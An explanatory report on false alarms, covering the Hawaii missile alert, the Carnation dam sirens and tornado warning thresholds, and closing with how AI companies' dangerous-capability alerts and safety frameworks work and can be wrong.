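Oliveira attributes part of the delay to staff wrongly believing that they had to consult FEMA before sending a correction. This probably added fairly little time, since they reached FEMA within a few minutes of deciding to call. They lost much more time before and after the call. Fifteen minutes passed between cancelling the alert and meeting to discuss a correction, and another 14 between logging in to write it and sending it. A prepared message and a rule about when to use it could have prevented most of both delays.

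Overloaded phone lines made the confusion worse. Many 911 calls did not connect, and calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's small staff, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). A state review found that saturated mobile networks kept key officials from reaching one another. The federal government offers priority phone services for emergencies, but no one at the agency reported using them. Still, FCC investigators found no evidence that congestion stopped staff from contacting other authorities or FEMA about the correction. The overload mainly harmed the public, who could not get through to ask whether the threat was real.

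### What people did before the correction

Hawaii residents who were surveyed described a calmer response to the alert than the "widespread panic" McGinnis told the Senate it had caused. *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) analysed what they wrote about their emotions, actions and trust. Most did not seek shelter immediately and instead looked for more information, according to *Don't panic* (Progressive Charlestown, 2019), a reprint of a university press release. Harlow reports in *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert* that a majority checked social media or contacted family and friends.

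This is the same milling that researchers found before the Joplin tornado, but here the message told people they had almost no time. Some of the checking worked. Nautilus reports that people who went online usually found reassurance sooner. In a separate study, many of those interviewed had listened for air raid sirens or noticed that there were none. The missing sirens were a useful clue, because the officers had only simulated sounding them during the drill.

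Some people believed the alert but didn't shelter because they didn't know where to go or thought that sheltering was pointless. A few went to the beach to drink wine. A cry-wolf effect can't explain these reactions, since residents had not received an earlier false missile alert on their phones. Many people will not take protective action even at the first warning.

The survey's evidence about later trust is mixed. At least one respondent said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next missile alert. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that people were more likely to say they would trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. The false alarm could have reduced trust largely in missile alerts. But people in Hawaii may have already trusted tsunami warnings more, because tsunamis reach the islands. The survey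 was done only after the alert, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The sample may also have favoured heavy social media users. According to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*, 16% of respondents had seen Gabbard's tweet and passed it on, which seems high for the whole state. If the sample was skewed in this way, the survey probably overstates how many people checked online and how quickly they learned that the alert was false.

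### What people wrote on Twitter

In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with tweets from the 38 minutes after it. They found 127,125 tweets and kept the 14,530 that were not reposts. Before the correction, people were trying to understand the alert, pass it on and find out if it was true, and many expressed fear. Afterwards, they also criticised the agency, complained that they had not known how to shelter, and asked questions such as "How can we trust the emergency alarm now?"

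Mistrust emerged as a theme only after people learned of the mistake. But Murthy and colleagues didn't report how many tweets fell into each theme, so the study doesn't establish how common mistrust was. They also selected tweets by words such as "ballistic" and "alarm", not by location, so some of the people who posted them could have been thousands of miles from Hawaii, reacting to the news.

Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver, psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, tracked the same people over time and measured their anxiety from the words they used on Twitter. They collected more than 1.2 million posts from more than 14,000 users who followed local accounts in Hawaii (Medical Xpress, 2019). The posts covered the six weeks before the alert and the three weeks after it, according to The Psychologist.

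Anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes while the alert was in force, or about 9% over the 38 minutes. According to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*, it kept rising even after the agency and Gabbard had tweeted corrections, which 35,000 users shared. Nobody had yet withdrawn the official alert from people's phones. Jones and Silver suggest that people either missed the corrections or didn't believe them. OC Weekly quotes their example of a user who was still sheltering after 20 minutes and asked "who knows who's right?"

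The size of the effect depended on how anxious people's posts had been before the alert. The table gives the results from the doctoral thesis on which the study is based, *A Big Social Media Data Approach to Studying the Psychological Impact* (Jones, 2018).

| Anxiety in posts before the alert | Change when the alert began | Time anxiety stayed elevated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5% higher | 41 hours |
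| Medium | 5.6% higher | 23 hours |
| High | 10.5% lower | None |

Regression to the mean could explain part of the difference between the groups. People whose posts were unusually anxious for a few weeks will probably write less anxious ones later, whatever happens, and people whose posts were unusually calm will probably write more anxious ones. The difference therefore does not show that the alert calmed anxious people. Regression to the mean does not explain why anxiety across all users rose by 4.6% on the day of the alert and stayed elevated for at least two days.

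A false alert can also make people anxious without making them trust alerts less. A frightened person might take the next alert more seriously, or might turn off alerts to avoid another fright.

None of these studies observed how people responded to a later real alert, although floods, a volcanic eruption and Hurricane Lane provided opportunities in Hawaii between April and September 2018. The state's summary of lessons from those disasters focuses on money, staffing and equipment, and does not discuss whether residents had become less willing to follow warnings.

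### A faster correction in Japan

Three days after the Hawaii alert, Japan's public broadcaster NHK told users of its apps and website that North Korea had probably launched a missile and that they should take cover. NHK blamed a switching error and said it knew of no resulting problems, according to iMediaEthics' *Japanese public broadcaster NHK tweets fake North Korean Missile alert*. It corrected the alert and apologized within about five minutes, according to Bach's *Japanese Broadcaster Issues Erroneous Missile Alert* (2018), or after about ten, according to DW's *Japan public TV sends false missile alert* (2018).

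NHK sent its correction through the same app to the people who had received the false alert. In Hawaii, the agency's first public correction reached only people who happened to see its social media accounts.

The quick correction probably spared people in Japan a lot of fear, but the comparison with Hawaii has limits. NHK's message did not sound on every phone in the country, as an official alert can. North Korea had also repeatedly fired missiles near or over Japan, so people there had more experience of such warnings. NHK's statement that it had heard of no problems is also much weaker evidence than a survey.

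### Eight false alarms in Carnation

Carnation, a small town in Washington state, is a better example of the effects of repeated false alarms. Its dam sirens sounded falsely eight times between July 2020 and March 2024. The first false alarm lasted 38 minutes, as long as Hawaii's. According to the City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025), town officials couldn't find out whether the dam was failing, and operators couldn't turn the sirens off even after learning that it wasn't.

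Later alarms had many causes, including water in the equipment, a short circuit, computer problems, human error and a display panel that operators could not read. Some happened while Seattle, which owns the dam, was installing new sirens to solve the problem. The reviewers thought it would be nearly impossible to prevent more false alarms without simplifying the system.

The dam was in good condition. An earlier assessment put its chance of failing at about 1 in 10,000 in any year. The sirens gave about two false alarms a year, so residents would hear roughly 20,000 false alarms for every real failure. Making the dam safer would raise that ratio.

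The reviewers found that some residents, officials and Seattle employees had lost confidence in the sirens. The mayor's account of waiting alone at the evacuation site fits this finding, but it doesn't prove that everyone else stayed at home. Nautilus reports that during the first alarm, most traffic headed west out of town and some people got stuck on blocked roads. After the eighth alarm, FOX 13 Seattle's *Carnation evacuated by another false alarm from Tolt River Dam* reported an immediate evacuation. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left each time, which is needed to measure a cry-wolf effect.

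Two days after the eighth alarm, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the dam's safety, told Seattle to look for alternatives. It wrote that the frequent tests and false alarms had "clearly become detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety". Seattle then turned the sirens off. This was reasonable because a flood would take at least an hour and a half to reach the town, leaving time to warn people by phone, radio and loudspeaker. If a flood could have arrived in ten minutes, the town might have had to keep the sirens even though they were unreliable.

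Seattle has now finished replacing the sirens. Since 2025 it has tested them aloud about once a year instead of every week, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt Dam Early Warning System*. Testing less often should reduce any warning fatigue, but it doesn't make an accidental activation less likely.

### What changed after the Hawaii alert

The state fired the officer who had sent the alert, and the agency got a new administrator. The governor asked the legislature for more than $2 million for emergency management, according to Ige, in *Statement by Gov. David Y. Ige*. The agency also made several changes to its procedures:

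- Two officers had to approve every alert and every test.
- Staff had a prepared message for correcting a false alert, and an "all clear" option in the software.
- Supervisors had to receive advance notice of drills and oversee them.
- The software supplier was to separate tests more clearly from live alerts.
- Missile drills stopped.

In April 2018, the FCC recommended similar precautions for the rest of the country but did not require them. It advised agencies to correct a false alert through the same systems that had sent it, and to keep phrases such as "This is not a drill" out of tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018). In *Statement of FCC Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel on Release of Final Report* (2018), Rosenworcel also called for a way to report false alerts. Such reports would help researchers estimate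 how common accidental activations are, which they can't do from the few that make the news.

Hawaii's members of Congress wanted the military to send any future missile alerts. One of them, Colleen Hanabusa, said people no longer trusted the state's system but would believe Pacific Command. By December 2019, federal officials were still discussing who should be responsible, and the state had shelved its missile warning programme. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 40 (2018)* (2019) says the agency no longer had a specific procedure for missile alerts, and cites the false alert, changes in world politics and a review of the agency's legal role as reasons.

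In both Hawaii and Carnation, false alarms helped persuade officials to shut down a warning channel. A real event can then happen without a warning, even if the public would still have responded to one.

### What one accident can show about repeated forecast errors

The Hawaii alert is weak evidence of how people respond to a long series of false tornado warnings. A single alert can't cause warning fatigue. Everyone in the state was also exposed to the same false alarm, so researchers couldn't compare them with a similar group that had experienced more or fewer.

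How much a false alert should reduce trust in the next one also depends on why it was false. Within an hour, people in Hawaii could learn that someone had mistaken a drill for an attack. This gave them good reason to doubt the agency's procedures, but not the military's ability to detect a missile. If the agency fixed its procedures and people knew it, they would have grounds to trust its next alert. When a tornado warning proves false, there may be no mistake to fix, and the next warning is about as likely to be false.

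On the other hand, people may judge an accident more harshly than a forecast that was reasonable at the time. More than a third of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed defined a false alarm as a warning given without good cause, a definition that fits the Hawaii alert much better than most false tornado warnings. One serious accident could therefore damage trust more than several ordinary forecast errors, although no study has compared the two directly.

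The findings about checking and correction are more likely to apply elsewhere. Many people wanted a second source before they acted, even though an official alert had told them to shelter immediately, and corrections on social media did not reach or convince everyone. An agency can prepare for both problems without knowing whether its next false alarm will come from a bad forecast or a badly run drill.

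## How should a warning threshold be set if false alarms cost credibility?

If everyone responded to every warning, an agency should warn whenever the chance of the event exceeds the cost-loss ratio. If false alarms make people less likely to respond, the best threshold may be higher. How much higher depends on how steeply the response falls, which researchers have not measured well. When acting takes little money or effort, a sensitive system is still better unless its false alarms cause a large share of the people who would otherwise respond to stop responding.

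### The basic rule

Suppose that acting on a warning costs C and prevents a loss of L if the event happens. People who act pay C in every case. People who do nothing lose L with probability p, so their average loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, which gives the rule:

act if p > C ÷ L

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. When six villagers run up the hill, they each lose an hour's work, worth $10, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is $60 ÷ $600, or 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false. The villagers stopped coming when about two in three had been false, which by this calculation was too soon.

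A 10% threshold can produce a false alarm ratio well below 90%, because some warnings go out when the danger is much more likely than 10%. If forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% were equally common, the ratio would be 45%. For rare dangers, most warnings would go out at probabilities just above 10%, and the ratio would be closer to 90%.

The rule is hard to apply because someone has to put a value on C and L. Forecasters can estimate p from their past forecasts, but Brooks and Correia wrote in 2018 that they knew of no work estimating the costs of the two kinds of error in tornado warnings. The costs also differ between users, while a siren has one threshold for everyone. A family with a basement can shelter with almost no effort, but a hospital has to move patients, so it may need a higher threshold.

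L should also include only the losses that acting would prevent. Sheltering in the basement doesn't protect the house from a tornado, so the value of the house doesn't belong in L.

### When people stop responding

The rule assumes that people act on every warning. Roulston and Smith drop this assumption by adding a compliance rate, q, which is the share of people who act when they receive a warning. The average cost of an occasion with a warning then becomes:

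q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

If q is the same at every threshold, the best threshold is still C ÷ L. A town where half the people ignore all warnings should therefore have the same threshold as a town where everyone responds. Low compliance is a reason to raise the threshold only if raising it would lead more people to respond.

In their simplest version, compliance equals the threshold, so that 30% of people respond if the agency warns at a 30% chance. If forecasts of every probability are equally common and acting costs almost nothing, then for a threshold t:

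share of losses prevented = t × (1 − t²)

The first term is the share of people who respond, and the second is the share of events that come with a warning. At a low threshold, nearly every event comes with a warning but almost nobody responds. Raising the threshold increases the response, until at very high values nearly everyone responds but most events come without a warning. The best value of t is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%, whereas the basic rule would put it near zero. Even at 58%, the warnings prevent only about 38% of the losses.

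At the time, the UK's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looked much too high by the basic rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it. But they chose their compliance formula because it was simple, so the close match with 58% is not evidence that 60% was the right threshold.

They then vary the strength of the cry-wolf effect. In one case, where the cost-loss ratio is 0.01 and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the average cost by more than half. Under their formula, compliance rises from 40% to 79% while the false alarm ratio falls from about 50% to 35%.

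That is a much stronger reaction than field studies have found, even though the model treats these people as only mildly intolerant. Trainor and colleagues estimated two coefficients from their tornado survey. These imply that the same drop in the ratio would raise compliance from 40% to only 47% or 57%, depending on which is used.

The gain from raising the threshold also shrinks for rare events. If people respond only to near-certain forecasts, and such forecasts hardly ever occur, no threshold works well. In those cases Roulston and Smith found that the best threshold reduced costs by less than 5%. The gain was also small when the cost-loss ratio was as high as 0.5, because the basic rule already sets a high threshold at that ratio. Their argument for a higher threshold is therefore strongest when the cost-loss ratio is low, confident forecasts are fairly common and people are moderately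 intolerant of false alarms. For tornado warnings, the cost-loss ratio is low for most households, but confident forecasts are probably not common enough.

A single curve also doesn't fully describe compliance. Roulston and Smith point out that people watch what their neighbours do and may react mainly to recent false alarms. If recent false alarms do matter most, the best threshold would change over time, and just after several false alarms an agency might want more evidence than usual before issuing a warning.

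### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a hazard causes 10 events. Acting on a warning costs 1 unit, and an event that catches people unprotected causes a loss of 200 units, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.005. The agency can choose between two warning thresholds.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 6 |
| Missed events | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 81 | 6 |
| False alarm ratio | 90% | 50% |
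| Total cost if everyone responds | 290 | 812 |
| Total cost if a share r responds | 2,000 − 1,710r | 2,000 − 1,188r |

If nobody responds, the 10 events cost 2,000. Under the sensitive setting, full response saves 9 × 200 = 1,800 and costs 90, because people act on all 90 warnings, so the net saving is 1,710. Under the strict setting, the net saving is 1,200 − 12 = 1,188.

If the same share of people responds under both settings, the sensitive one is always better. The strict setting is better only if the response rate under the sensitive setting is less than 1,188 ÷ 1,710, or about 69%, of the rate under the strict one. For example, if 80% of people respond to strict warnings, the strict setting is better only if fewer than 56% respond to sensitive ones.

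The formula for earthquake alerts by Minson and colleagues gives the same answer once it includes the response:

share of losses saved = response × probability of detection × [1 − cost-loss ratio ÷ (1 − false alarm ratio)]

When acting takes very little effort, the part in square brackets is close to 1, so the formula reduces to roughly response multiplied by detection. Here the strict setting detects two-thirds as many events as the sensitive one, so the break-even point is close to two-thirds. As a rule of thumb, for any protective action this easy, a lower threshold is worth having as long as detection rises by a larger factor than response falls. This is why low thresholds look so attractive for earthquake alerts, where acting takes a few seconds.

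#### Trying it with tornado data

The survey by Trainor and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far the response might fall. Moving from the strict to the sensitive setting raises the false alarm ratio by 40 percentage points, from 50% to 90%. With the survey's coefficients of −0.020 per point for any protective action and −0.049 for sheltering, that increase would multiply the odds of taking any protective action by about 0.45 and the odds of sheltering by about 0.14.

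Suppose 80% of people respond under the strict setting, which gives a total cost of about 1,050. The table shows the results under the sensitive setting.

| Effect of each extra percentage point | Response | Total cost | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 632 | Sensitive |
| −0.020 | 64% | 901 | Sensitive |
| −0.049 | 36% | 1,384 | Strict |

The first row corresponds to Lim and colleagues' finding that the local false alarm ratio did not predict what people did. The answers in the other two rows are opposite, although both coefficients come from the same survey.

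A false alarm can do much more harm by weakening the response to later warnings than by prompting needless action. Acting on a false alarm adds 1 unit of loss. The sensitive setting adds 75 false alarms, and with the weaker coefficient the lost response adds 269 units, or about 3.6 per added false alarm. With the stronger coefficient, it adds about 10 units per added false alarm.

This illustration doesn't establish which threshold a weather service should use. The two settings are equally good at a coefficient of about −0.029, which is within the margins of error of both survey estimates. The −0.020 estimate counts people who only looked for more information, which doesn't protect anyone by itself. The −0.049 estimate is closer to what matters in a tornado, but using it here ignores people who took those milder steps. Both estimates may reflect differences between places rather than the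 effect of false alarms.

Even with the weaker coefficient, the strict setting is better if fewer than about 64% of people respond to warnings under it. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the survey's results, because a 40-point change in the ratio is much larger than any the US weather service has made.

The casualty records provide a separate check. In this example, Cho and Kurdzo's equation predicts about 6% fewer casualties under the sensitive setting. That advantage is small, and it doesn't account for the burden of sheltering unnecessarily 81 times.

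### How US tornado warnings became more selective

The US weather service has both raised and lowered its warning threshold. In fiscal year 2005 it missed its target for false alarms. Its parent agency, NOAA, explained that with the technology of the time, better detection meant more false alarms. NOAA added that emergency managers and the media had called a higher false alarm ratio "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and greater accuracy.

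Opinion about false alarms changed after the tornadoes of spring 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and the local forecaster James Spann said he had no doubt that the high ratio "killed people". Harold Brooks told the newspaper that the weather service's interviews in Joplin, where residents had become used to the sirens, were a key reason for the new focus on false alarms.

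From 2012, forecasters seem to have required more evidence before issuing a warning. The table combines the detection figures from Brooks and Correia with the false alarm ratios reported by The Christian Science Monitor.

| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning before touchdown | 70% | 53% |
| Tornadoes with a first warning after touchdown | 9% | 13% |
| Tornadoes with no warning | 21% | 35% |
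| False alarm ratio | 73% | 70% |

Late warnings became more common, as one would expect if forecasters were waiting for confirmation. Among tornadoes with a warning before touchdown, the average lead time also fell, from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016.

Brooks and Correia considered whether the tornadoes had changed. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes was similar before and after 2011, and the small change in it explained less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Large outbreaks became less common, which should have made forecasting harder and increased both misses and false alarms. But false alarms fell, as they would with a higher warning threshold.

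Between 2011 and 2015, the service gave up a lot of detection for a small reduction in false alarms. Advance detection fell by almost six percentage points for each percentage point cut from the false alarm ratio, whereas Brooks and Correia's model predicts a fall of two. Shorter warnings probably account for part of the difference, and figures for single years are also noisy.

#### Did the change save lives?

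Spann's view has some support from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which linked higher false alarm ratios to more deaths and injuries. But the same kind of evidence suggests that the small reduction in the ratio after 2011 would bring little benefit. In Cho and Kurdzo's equation, a ratio 3 points lower means about 2% fewer casualties. If the extra missed tornadoes were as dangerous as the rest, the loss of advance warnings would mean about 16% more casualties. The ratio would have had to fall by about 26 points to offset that.

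However, the extra misses were less dangerous than the rest, because detection fell most for tornadoes rated EF0 and EF1, the two weakest categories, which harm few people. For a violent tornado that would have had a warning under either threshold, a lower false alarm ratio only helps. The true effect of the change on casualties could therefore be a small increase or a small decrease.

The shorter lead times may not have mattered much either. Brooks and Correia cite earlier research that found that deaths fell as lead times rose to 15 minutes, with little or no benefit beyond that. The new average is still just above 15 minutes. But many tornadoes come with less warning than average, and people in mobile homes may need every minute to reach a shelter.

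Comparing deaths before and after 2012 would not settle the dispute. In its reply to the Commerce Department's evaluation, NOAA said that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of those kill only one person. With about 1,400 tornadoes a year, that is around 20 deadly ones, and a few of them account for most of the deaths. A single tornado through the middle of a city could change the death count more than several years of better or worse warnings.

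#### What the official targets reward

The evaluation by Bewley and colleagues (inspector general report OIG-25-026-I, July 2025), which has figures up to fiscal year 2022, found that the National Weather Service had missed both its detection target and its 13-minute lead-time target every year since 2011. *The Awful State of the National Weather Service's Storm Warning Program* (2025), a post on the Mike Smith Enterprises Blog, which has long criticized the service, says the findings confirm that storm warnings are not meeting their goals.

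The service does better on the worst storms than its averages show. Warnings for tornadoes rated EF3 or higher have met the lead-time target since 2008. Weaker tornadoes make up 97% of the total, so they determine whether the service meets the overall target. A forecaster could improve the official score by warning of more weak tornadoes, even if this did little to prevent deaths.

The targets also conflict. Under the assumptions of the earlier signal detection table, detecting 72% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 71% requires a d′ of about 1.44. Brooks and Correia estimate that the service's d′ was between 1 and 1.35 in 2008–2011. The official measure gives some credit for late warnings, so the real gap is a little smaller. But as long as a gap remains, forecasters can't meet both targets, and since 2011 they have usually met the false alarm target.

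Bewley and colleagues also found that the service has no data on how the public responds to its warnings, and no official measure of whether they reduce deaths. Without these, it can't tell how much credibility it loses when it issues a false alarm. They recommended developing measures of deaths and economic losses. NOAA partly agreed, and offered to internally test a measure based on deaths. It objected to counting economic losses because most of the damage is to buildings, which warnings can't protect.

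### Ways to soften the trade-off

#### Better forecasts

Better forecasts can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) describes Warn-on-Forecast, a new computer forecasting system that has given up to two hours' notice of tornadoes. The weather service began using it on a demonstration basis in 2025.

Longer notice also complicates the choice of threshold. The chance that a tornado will hit any particular place is lower two hours ahead than ten minutes ahead, and waiting in a basement for two hours is more disruptive than waiting for ten minutes. Early notice may be more useful for other actions, such as driving from a mobile home to a sturdier building.

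#### Smaller warned areas

Warning a smaller area means fewer people shelter for nothing, and it gives those who are still warned more reason to shelter. Suppose a household in a warned area has a 1 in 400 chance of a direct hit. If forecasters could halve the area and still be sure it included the tornado's path, that chance would double to 1 in 200. The household would have twice as much reason to shelter, even though the official false alarm ratio would be the same.

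In October 2007 the US weather service stopped warning whole counties and began warning smaller areas, so fewer people had to hear each warning. Brooks and Correia found little or no visible change in the share of tornadoes missed or in lead time. That is encouraging, but their data don't show whether people in the smaller areas became more willing to shelter.

NOAA is working towards a further step called Threats-in-Motion, in which the warned area would move with the storm. Warned areas can only shrink so far, because a very small one would exclude some of the places a tornado might reach. Forecasters would then record more close calls as both a miss and a false alarm.

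#### Graded warnings

An agency can also keep the sensitive setting but issue its less certain warnings at a lower level. In the worked example, the 12 strict warnings, covering 6 events, could form the top level, and the other 78, covering 3 events, could form a lower level that asks people to get ready. If 80% of people respond to the top level and a share s protect themselves at the lower level, the total cost is about 1,050 − 522s.

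Using two warning levels is better than using the strict setting alone if anyone responds to the lower level. With the weaker tornado coefficient, it is also better than the single sensitive setting if more than about 28% of people respond to the lower level. But about 96% of the lower-level warnings would be false, and the advantage could vanish if they made people doubt the top level too.

US forecasters already issue three levels of tornado alert: a watch, a warning and, for the most serious cases, an emergency. The evidence that people respond differently to finer distinctions is weak. The "tornado possible" label that Ellis and colleagues studied in Tennessee did little to make people expect a tornado.

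#### Probabilities

Roulston and Smith favour giving people the probability itself. Users can then apply their own cost-loss ratios, and forecasters no longer have to guess how intolerant the public is of false alarms. A hospital might act at a 40% probability and a family at 5%.

In the road-salting experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, adding a probability helped more than raising the threshold. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared probabilities with advice in a simpler game. Each of 240 students played 100 rounds, and in each round could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. This protection cost 25 tokens in some groups and 75 in others. The chance of the loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Some students saw the probability, some saw advice to pay or take the risk, some saw both and some saw neither.

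When protection cost 75 tokens, the best choice without a forecast was to take the risk. A forecast was useful mainly when it indicated that students should pay for protection instead, as a warning does. Probabilities were better at getting people to change their usual choice, while flat advice was better at keeping them to it when it was right. Bolton and Katok found a stronger cry-wolf effect with flat advice, which they attribute to its false certainty. Giving people both captured most of the benefits of each.

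The loss in this game was as likely as not, so the game is weak evidence about dangers that are rare even during a warning. In *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments closer to the real case, comparing an ordinary tornado warning map with five versions that also showed probabilities. The probabilities improved people's understanding and increased their trust, although colour-coded versions led to several misunderstandings.

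The effect of showing people probabilities depended on where the researchers drew the edge of the warned area. When the edge was at a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made more correct decisions where the chance was high but fewer where it was low, and their decisions were no better overall. When the edge was at about 30%, their decisions were better overall. In interviews, people who had experienced tornadoes said they wouldn't shelter at a 10% chance, but would look for information and tell others.

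This is a problem for the basic rule, which may recommend sheltering at 10% or much less. Someone told that the chance is only 10% may reasonably trust the forecaster more and still not take shelter. An agency that wants people to act on small chances of a disaster would do better to give clear advice along with the probability, as the results of Bolton and Katok also suggest.

Giving forecasts as probabilities doesn't remove the cry-wolf effect. *Weathering Climate Change* reports an experiment in which farmers used probabilistic weather forecasts. Those who experienced false alarms made worse decisions in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

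#### Explaining errors quickly

Explaining a false alarm takes little effort and doesn't require changing the threshold. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, says that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before. It adds that information after the event can make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms.

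The advice is plausible, but the evidence behind it is thinner than the evidence on probabilities. In a follow-up study, Bolton and Katok told students how the advice in their game was worked out, and found little sign that this could replace the probabilities. LeClerc's students ignored a similar explanation. Explaining a false alarm is different from explaining a method, because it can tell people something about that particular warning, such as that a tornado passed two miles to the north.

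For tornadoes, such messages would be easy to test. The weather service could send an explanation after false alarms in some randomly chosen warned areas but not in others, then compare how many people shelter at the next warning.

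## How do alerts about AI capabilities work, and how can they be wrong?

An AI capability alert is a finding, usually by the company that built a model, that the model has a dangerous ability or may soon have one. The company can then add safeguards before anyone is harmed. Some alerts are false because the tests were too easy or because the company ran so many of them. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability, especially if testers prompt the model badly or test it too late. These errors are harder to count than those in tornado warnings, because effective safeguards prevent the harm that would confirm an alert was right.

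### From a dangerous ability to a decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 AI companies. Most describe dangerous levels of ability and use test results to determine whether a model has reached them. The usual steps are:

1. The company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and describes the ability it would need. This description is the capability threshold.
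2. It chooses tests to stand in for that ability, since nobody can let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds.
3. It decides which results would suggest that a model has the ability or is close to it.
4. When a model gets such a result, experts examine the evidence and the company decides what to do. It may add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or conclude that the model is still well short of the threshold.

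The tests measure an ability only indirectly, so a model can pass them without having the ability or fail them despite having it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for cyberattacks can be hard to set and evaluate.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment.

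When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. But if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. This makes sense if the tests were too easy, but it also lets a company that wants to release a model decide, after seeing the result, that the threshold was set wrongly.

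OpenAI has two thresholds for each main type of danger. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while one at the "Critical" level could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before a High model is released, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary. In May 2026, OpenAI called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August the company was planning to revise it.

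Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets capability thresholds, but it doesn't specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed one, because Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for that. Anthropic instead asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to carrying out alone. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

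Leaving the tests open lets Anthropic drop one that no longer measures anything useful, but outsiders then have no fixed standard for judging whether an alert came too late or should have come at all.

### An early warning and a precaution

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack skills but not the critical level. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards. A successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document.

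The 2025 alert was a false alarm by the definition used for tornadoes, because the critical level was not reached in the period Google had in mind. But Google had said only that it might be reached, and a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain isn't wrong when the day stays dry. The alert was closer to a tornado watch than a warning. It would take many such alerts to show whether Google's estimates were too high, and so far there have been very few. If each new model reaches the same alert threshold, the alert becomes less informative, because it no longer separates models close to the critical level from models that are not.

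In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards were designed mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and better protection against theft of the model.

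The uncertainty remained in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy and admitted that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It gave biological weapons as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

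When Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability, it added the safeguards anyway. This addressed its own uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledged that it still had a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. Others have much less reason to spend money when a company says "we can't rule it out" than when it can show what its model did.

### Alerts in 2026

#### OpenAI and Astra

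On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown security flaws in many important, well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

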